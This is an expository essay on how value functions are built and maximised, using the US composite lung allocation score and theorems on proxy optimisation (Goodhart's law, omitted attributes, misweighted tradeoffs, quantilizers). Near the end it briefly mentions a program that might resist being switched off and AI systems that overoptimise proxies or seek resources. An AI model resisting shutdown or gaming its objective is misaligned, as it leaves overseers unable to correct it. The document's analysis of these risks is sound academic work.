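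A respondent who finds two patients equally deserving loses nothing by choosing one on Monday and the other on Friday, but the choice matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. An open lottery between patients with nearly equal scores might be fairer than a formula that permanently ranks one above the other because of a respondent's mood.

### The American score for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs from dead donors in the United States. Under its old rules for lungs, candidates came first if they were near the donor hospital and had the donor's blood type. *Identical versus compatible blood typing* gives the distance limit for this first group as 250 miles. Within each group, the Lung Allocation Score determined the order. A candidate 251 miles away could therefore rank below a much less urgent candidate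 249 miles away.

OPTN (2021) proposed to remove these boundaries by giving each candidate a single composite allocation score. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) fitted such a score to the rankings the old rules had produced, to estimate the trade-offs those rules made without stating them. In one of its estimates, 25 points on the Lung Allocation Score offset about 143 nautical miles of distance.

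The composite score is an additive value function with a maximum of 100 points. The table shows the points available when the score took effect in March 2023, with two invented candidates for the same lungs.

| Attribute | Maximum | Maria, 62 | David, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 15 | 19 |
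| Biological disadvantage: blood type, immune sensitivity, height (5 each) | 15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Previously donated an organ while alive | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the candidate | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 36.5 | 30 |

Maria would be offered the lungs first, mainly because she is in greater danger. If David had once given a kidney to his brother, he would have 35 points and still be second. If he were 17, he would have 50 and come first. Candidates get points for being easy to reach because long journeys cost money and can damage the lungs, but these points don't measure how much a candidate deserves or needs a transplant. They may also favour people who can afford to move or to register at several hospitals. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* criticises this advantage of wealth in earlier allocation systems.

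The order depends on how the network divides the points. If the risk of dying were worth up to 10 points and survival after a transplant up to 40, Maria's total would be 38.3 and David's 39, so David would be first.

### How the network chose the weights

The network consulted people through the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two attributes at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, and survival three times as important as ease of transport. If she is consistent, she considers urgency six times as important as ease of transport, and the weights are 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for ease of transport.

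People are rarely so consistent. She might instead say that urgency is four times as important as transport. A common way to set the weights is then to take the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios. For urgency, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. For survival it is the cube root of ½ × 1 × 3, about 1.14, and for transport the cube root of ¼ × ⅓ × 1, about 0.44. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives weights of about 56%, 32% and 12%.

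As with lives and promises, such ratios mean little unless the participant knows the range of each attribute. Asking participants to choose between two described patients, as in the kidney studies, avoids this problem.

Nearly 200 people completed the exercise in the summer and early autumn of 2020. According to OPTN (2020), 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% (only about 60 people) were patients and 9% worked for organisations that recover organs from donors. They knew far more about transplants than the volunteers on Mechanical Turk, but they were not a sample of the American public, and hospital staff have a professional interest in the rules. The exercise also didn't set the weights. The lung committee discussed the results, prepared to repeat the exercise itself and then developed a proposal, so the score reflects a committee's decision after consultation more than the average view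 of any population.

Some of the choices the committee had to make were hidden in how the attributes were defined. In a discussion recorded by OPTN (2020), staff explained that the formula for predicting survival after a transplant took account of age above 45. Giving survival more weight would therefore move older candidates down the list, even though adults receive no points for age itself. The committee's chair asked why the formula used 45 when newer data suggested 55. Participants who gave survival a large weight might not have realised that they were also affecting the priority of a 50-year-old candidate.

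### Blood type O and the correction of 2023

Before the score took effect, a study by the Cleveland Clinic and the national transplant registry projected that it would reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to Medical Xpress' *New method of donor-lung distribution expected to decrease deaths* (2023). *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* cites early analyses suggesting that the score improved access for some disadvantaged groups, including people who need more than one organ. But within months, it became clear that candidates with blood type O were doing worse than the network had intended. Their transplant rate had fallen, while candidates with other blood types were benefiting.

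Suppose that, of every 100 donors, 45 have type O blood, 40 type A, 11 type B and 4 type AB. Type O candidates can use lungs from only the 45 type O donors, while type A candidates can use lungs from the 85 donors with type O or type A blood. The old rules gave type O candidates some protection by putting people with the donor's own blood type first. Under the new score, a type A candidate with one more point than a type O candidate would receive type O lungs first, even though she could also have used lungs from a type A donor.

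The score included up to five points for blood type to compensate for this, but the number a candidate actually gets depends on the scale that converts a disadvantage into points. Let s be the share of donors whose lungs a candidate can't use, which is 0.55 for type O. A straight line, 5s, would give a type O candidate 2.75 points. A steep curve such as 5 × (100^s – 1)/99 has the same maximum but would give her only about 0.6. Under the curve, most of the points go only to people who can use almost no donors' lungs. That may be sensible for candidates whose immune systems would reject most organs, but no blood type rules out nearly all donors.

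In September 2023 the network changed the blood type scale to give type O candidates more points. Unlike Oregon's commissioners, who moved treatments one at a time, the network changed a rule that applies to every candidate. It had already said that the score should offset biological disadvantages, and transplant rates can show whether the correction worked.

More careful questioning of the public could hardly have prevented the mistake. Someone choosing between a type O candidate and a type A candidate for a pair of lungs can't see how often similar choices will send type O lungs to people who could have accepted another type, because that depends on all the donors and everybody else on the waiting list. The right number of points is therefore the number that gives people with different blood types a fair chance of a transplant, not a measure of how much anyone values having blood type O.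 The network can find that number only through simulation or experience.

### Organs that bypass the list

A formula can also fail because people don't follow it. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the federal agency that oversees the network reported in October 2025 that more lungs were going to people out of sequence, with candidates higher on the list passed over. The rise coincided with the introduction of the composite score. To improve compliance, the network's board made emergency changes that took effect before the usual consultation was complete.

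Doctors and organ recovery staff who bypass the list may object to the values behind it. They may also just want to place lungs before the lungs become unusable, since a list without regional boundaries can require offers to many distant hospitals. The timing doesn't prove that the score caused the rise. Even if it did, the problem might be that the score gives too few points for efficiency, not how it ranks patients' needs.

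### The kidney version

The network planned to extend the approach to other organs, but by early 2025 the kidney version was still a proposal. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) set out its possible attributes, scales and weights for a public consultation that ran from 21 January to 19 March.

In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), commenters support the general idea but worry about cost, complexity and the risk that more kidneys will go unused if sicker patients have priority. One participant thought the proposal resembled an earlier system that the transplant community had rejected. Commenters also asked whether small differences between scores mean anything, and whether the network should group similar candidates together. Their doubt about small differences is reasonable because people's judgements are unstable,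 and a difference of a tenth of a point could easily disappear if the same people chose the weights on another day. But grouping would bring back the kind of boundaries that the composite score was meant to remove.

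## What follows when an incorrect value function is maximised

A formula that does well on average but is badly wrong about a few cases can be good enough for a psychologist who wants to describe people's judgements, but not for a transplant service that offers each organ to the candidate with the highest score. The service mainly needs the formula to be right about the candidates near the top.

Suppose a formula scores 1,000 options from 0 to 100. It is right about 999 of them, none of which is perfect, but it gives 100 to the worst option, whose true value is 0. The average error is a tenth of a point, yet anyone who picks the option with the highest score gets the worst one. If the formula had instead given 30 points to a hundred bad options that deserved 10, the best option would still have been chosen. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a similar distinction between errors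 in the scores that developers use to train AI systems. The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad option above the best one. If the system improves step by step, a middling score for a bad option can also do harm, because the system may linger near that option.

Random errors matter too. Suppose the true values of 1,000 options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the formula adds an independent normal error with the same spread. The highest score will be about 96 on average, but the option that receives it will be worth only about 73, because it came top partly through being overrated. That is still far better than a random choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this model and finds that maximising does little harm when the errors are normal. If huge errors are more common than in a normal distribution,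 pushing the score higher can make the true value worse, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in British monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine, but it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a new policy can change how people behave. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that counts publications to measure research success. The count may be informative at first, but if the department tries to maximise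 it, researchers can flood journals with variations of the same paper.

A proxy is a value function that someone uses in place of the true one. Most of the theorems about maximising proxies come from research on AI, but they apply to any strong maximiser, meaning any person, organisation or program that searches widely for the option with the highest score. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* treats proxy failure as an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems generally.

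### Leaving out an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that ignore some of the attributes people care about. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and its true value is U(s). They make the following assumptions:

- U is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same.
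- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in some of the attributes, and ignores at least one.

The maximiser starts from some feasible state and moves through others until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. According to Theorem 1, if the maximiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the maximiser could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

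Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 7), a true value of 17. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, so the site maximises the sum of those two. The table shows what happens if the two omitted attributes shrink in proportion to each other.

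| Revenue and engagement, each | Proxy | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true value of 20, and maximising the proxy initially brings the site very close to that value. A designer who checked the results at that point would have good reason to trust the proxy. But the final increase of about 1% in the proxy lowers true value by nearly two points, because the site loses its remaining diversity and well-being and gains almost no extra revenue or engagement.

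Theorem 1 does not imply that maximising a proxy always does harm. If the same site started at (2, 2, 2, 2), worth 8, it would still end at 14.1, a large improvement. Omitting an attribute can also be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can't exceed 5. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the best state is (0, 5), which also maximises the proxy.

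### How far the true value can fall

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For each number u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true value of at least u, ignoring the floors. They require this set to be compact for every u, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Going far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has a true value below u. Under this condition, for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that maximising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to u or less. The condition is also necessary, so no weaker one gives this guarantee for every proxy.

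In another of Neth's examples, x is happiness, y is beauty, the true value is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. Someone who maximises only happiness pushes beauty to the lowest level allowed. If that level is 0, happiness and the total are both about 4.25. If it is –10, happiness rises to about 4.32 and the total falls to about –5.7. If it is –100, happiness is still about 4.32, but the total is about –95.7. The maximiser gives up large amounts of beauty for tiny gains in happiness because the proxy gives no weight to beauty.

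Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their website also meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but strictly it doesn't. Resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so negative values use resources too, and reducing an attribute below 0 frees none. The maximiser would stop at 0 however low the floor was, and the site would still be worth 14.1.

Neth thinks that compactness doesn't capture what goes wrong. It is too weak because it allows cases where maximising the proxy helps. With a floor of 0, someone who starts with two units each of happiness and beauty, worth 4, ends with a value of 4.25. It is also too strong because it excludes every value function that has a lowest possible value. Squeezing x + y into a range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve changes neither the ranking of states nor the maximiser's choice, but it makes compactness fail. This is a good objection, since a change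 of scale shouldn't determine whether a choice is harmful.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state with the highest true value has some omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to any of these states. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than they were. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so neither requires an interval scale.

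Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. On the website, the designers could let diversity fall to 0 and raise the other three attributes to 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, which is slightly better than the original 17. The same is true for well-being, so the condition fails. Maximising the proxy still does harm, because it drives both omitted attributes to 0, and no state with both at 0 is worth more than 14.1.

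### The right attributes with the wrong weights

Neth points out that a proxy can also include every relevant attribute but combine them incorrectly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study these "tradeoff proxies" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. The true function and the proxy are both continuous and strictly increasing in the same attributes, but they may differ in how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of another.

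Their Theorem 6.1 uses the idea of an efficient point, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, then for any number η below the highest true value (and no lower than the lowest), these two statements are equivalent:

- Some efficient point has a true value of η or less.
- Some tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic, meaning that a sufficiently strong maximiser of it will bring the expected true value down to η or less, or as close to η as we like, wherever it starts and however it searches.

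If two attributes, a and b, can't be negative and must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1, the feasible combinations form a quarter of a disc, and the efficient points lie on its curved edge. If the true value is 2a + b, its maximum is √5 ≈ 2.24, at about (0.89, 0.45). Someone who reverses the weights and maximises a + 2b chooses about (0.45, 0.89) instead, which has a true value of only about 1.79.

The worst efficient point is (0, 1), which is worth 1, and maximising some tradeoff proxy must lead there. One such proxy is b + 0.1a³. It always increases with a, but near (0, 1) the increase is too small to offset the necessary loss of b. Cross and colleagues describe a similar case in a restaurant, where a program whose value function increases with both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

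Having the right attributes gives some protection. Maximising a tradeoff proxy will never lead to (0, 0), which is worth nothing, because other points have more of both attributes. The loss also depends on how wrong the weights are. With the proxy 1.8a + 1.2b, the true value falls only from 2.24 to 2.22. A committee with roughly correct weights therefore risks a smaller loss than the theorem may suggest.

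### Rare errors and random checks

In another example from Cross and colleagues, a program controls two railway switches. The best outcome, worth 0.9, is for both trains to go straight on. Turning only one train causes a delay, which lowers the value to 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train turns. Turning both causes a crash, worth 0. The proxy gives the first three outcomes the same values but gives the crash a score of 1.

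Cross and colleagues represent the strength of a maximiser by a number k. In one version, the probability of an outcome is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by e^(k × score). If all four outcomes are equally likely at first, the crash has a probability of 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50. As k rises through these values, the expected true value falls from 0.5 to about 0.49, 0.26 and 0.01. The error is therefore hard to see in the results of a weak maximiser.

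Theorem 4.1 generalises the example to any finite number N of options whose true values are at least 0 and below 1, and are not all the same. If the proxy can be wrong about a proportion β of the options, a catastrophic proxy, whose maximum is the worst option, exists exactly when β ≥ 1/N. A single error is enough, because the proxy could give the worst option a score of 1. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, so to rule out disaster by this method alone, a tester would have to ensure an error rate below 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, which means no errors. Theorem 4.2 is slightly more encouraging. If m options are perfect and the true function takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy needs at least m + 1 errors, because it must underrate all the perfect options and overrate a bad one.

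Theorem 5.1 covers options that vary continuously, such as the positions of objects in a room. The true function and the proxy are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. Testers draw options from a continuous distribution, and the proxy passes if the probability that it differs from the true function by more than α is less than β. For any α and β above 0, some catastrophic proxy passes. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a spike to the true function at its worst point. They can make the spike so thin that testers almost never draw an option from it, but a strong maximiser will find it because it has the highest score.

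These results show a weakness in validating a formula by sampling. If an investigator tests a formula on 1,000 random cases and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. The formula could still be wrong about nearly 3,000 options in a set of a million. If only one of the million is disastrous, her sample has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

A limit on the largest error would be much more useful. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the option it ranks first is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the proxy can overrate its top choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Random checks can't establish such a limit unless we assume that the errors change gradually from one option to the next, so it makes sense to check the highest-scoring options separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating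 a proxy under the selection pressures it will face in use, and notes that not every proxy becomes harmful.

### What the theorems leave open

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that anybody is likely to build one. They describe their proxy with a spike as unnatural. To judge the danger, we would need to know how likely we are to arrive at each possible proxy when estimating a value function. They suggest that training might favour simple functions, but the probabilities would depend on how we measure simplicity.

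Simplicity partly protects ordinary formulas against isolated errors. An additive function with a few smooth attributes can't give an enormous score to one option and normal scores to all similar options. Its errors are more likely to affect many options, which makes them easier to detect by sampling. But a simple formula can still produce isolated errors if its inputs are wrong, as when a clerk enters a cost of $50 instead of $5,000. Simplicity also encourages investigators to leave attributes out.

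The damage also depends on how many options the maximiser has. Oregon's first ranking gave no special weight to preventing death, but the formula only ordered a fixed list of treatments, so it could not produce new ways to sacrifice lives for dental care. The theorems about missing attributes concern the long run, and Neth notes that they do not show how quickly the damage appears.

Both models assume that more of each attribute is always better. Clara's ratings of the rescues violate this assumption, because she thought keeping the promise made a small rescue better and a large one worse. We could redescribe the attributes to avoid the reversal, but then the designers would need to know the right description before the theorems applied.

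The models also assume that a true value function exists. Neth's conditions require less, since Actual Balance needs only a ranking, which may be incomplete. But the assumption still matters when people disagree. In the quarter disc, 2a + b and a + 2b might represent the values of two groups rather than a true function and a mistaken one. Each group would then see the other's function as a harmful proxy. If either group gets its way, the outcome is worth 2.24 to that group and 1.79 to the other. The point (0.71, 0.71) is worth 2.12 to both, but these values don't determine whether that compromise is fair.

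### Changing the function during use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy as circumstances change. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra value from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase uses. On the website, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the first two attributes are the most sensitive at (2, 2, 6, 7), which explains why the proxy works well at first. Theorem 3 shows that, close to the starting state, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is a reliable guide, provided their sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest and the maximiser doesn't waste resources. If the maximiser might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

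They get a stronger result by choosing the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and holding the others constant. On the website, the process would go as follows:

1. Trade well-being for revenue until both are 5.48. The total rises from 17 to 18.95.
2. Trade diversity for engagement until both are 4.47. The total rises to 19.90.
3. Trade revenue for engagement until both are 5. The total rises to 19.95.
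4. Trade well-being for diversity until both are 5. The total reaches 20, the maximum.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, which they could hardly do without knowing the true function. If they could, they wouldn't need a proxy. The maximiser must also leave the other attributes unchanged, including ones that nobody can measure. A less ambitious approach would hold diversity and well-being at their original levels and use the site's spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to 2.74 each, for a total of about 18.5. Even this requires someone to know which attributes must stay constant.

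A more practical version is to stop when things get worse. People need only notice the direction of change, as the American transplant network did when it saw transplant rates fall for candidates with blood type O. In the website example, they could stop near 20 without calculating a true value. Neth favours this approach but warns that harm may appear late or have other causes. An institution may also have legal reasons to continue, and a program might resist being switched off.

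Whether a better function is worth finding depends on how much value is lost by maximising the proxy. Neth compares the true value of the proxy's choice with the best possible value and with the starting value. For the website, it is 5.9 points below the best possible value and 2.9 points below the starting value. If finding and using the true function used up more than 5.9 points of value, maximising the proxy would be better than maximising the true function, but leaving the site unchanged would be better still.

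### Choosing among good options

Another remedy is to maximise less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how strongly it optimises. Part of that argument relies on the further assumption that such systems would tend to seek certain means, such as resources, whatever their goals. The case for restraint with other maximisers does not require that assumption.

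Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by the proxy. In the example with 1,000 options, a maximiser always picks the disastrous one, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 that score highest, so its chance of disaster is 1%. More generally, if a disaster has probability p under the base distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is at most p/q.

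*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that this protection has drawbacks. Choosing at random from the top tenth usually gives up some value, and the method works only if the base distribution is safe. The protection also weakens with repetition. If each choice carries a 1% risk of disaster, 100 independent choices carry a 63% chance of at least one. Random choice also doesn't correct the wrong weights, so if a proxy overvalues b, its top tenth will still contain too many options with a lot of b and too little a.

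A hospital might also struggle to explain why it funded a randomly chosen treatment over one with a higher score. It could instead use the formula to produce a shortlist and ask people to choose from it. They would catch an obvious error, such as a fatal treatment at the top of the list. They would be less likely to catch the omission of an attribute whose loss takes years to notice, such as patients' trust in their doctors.
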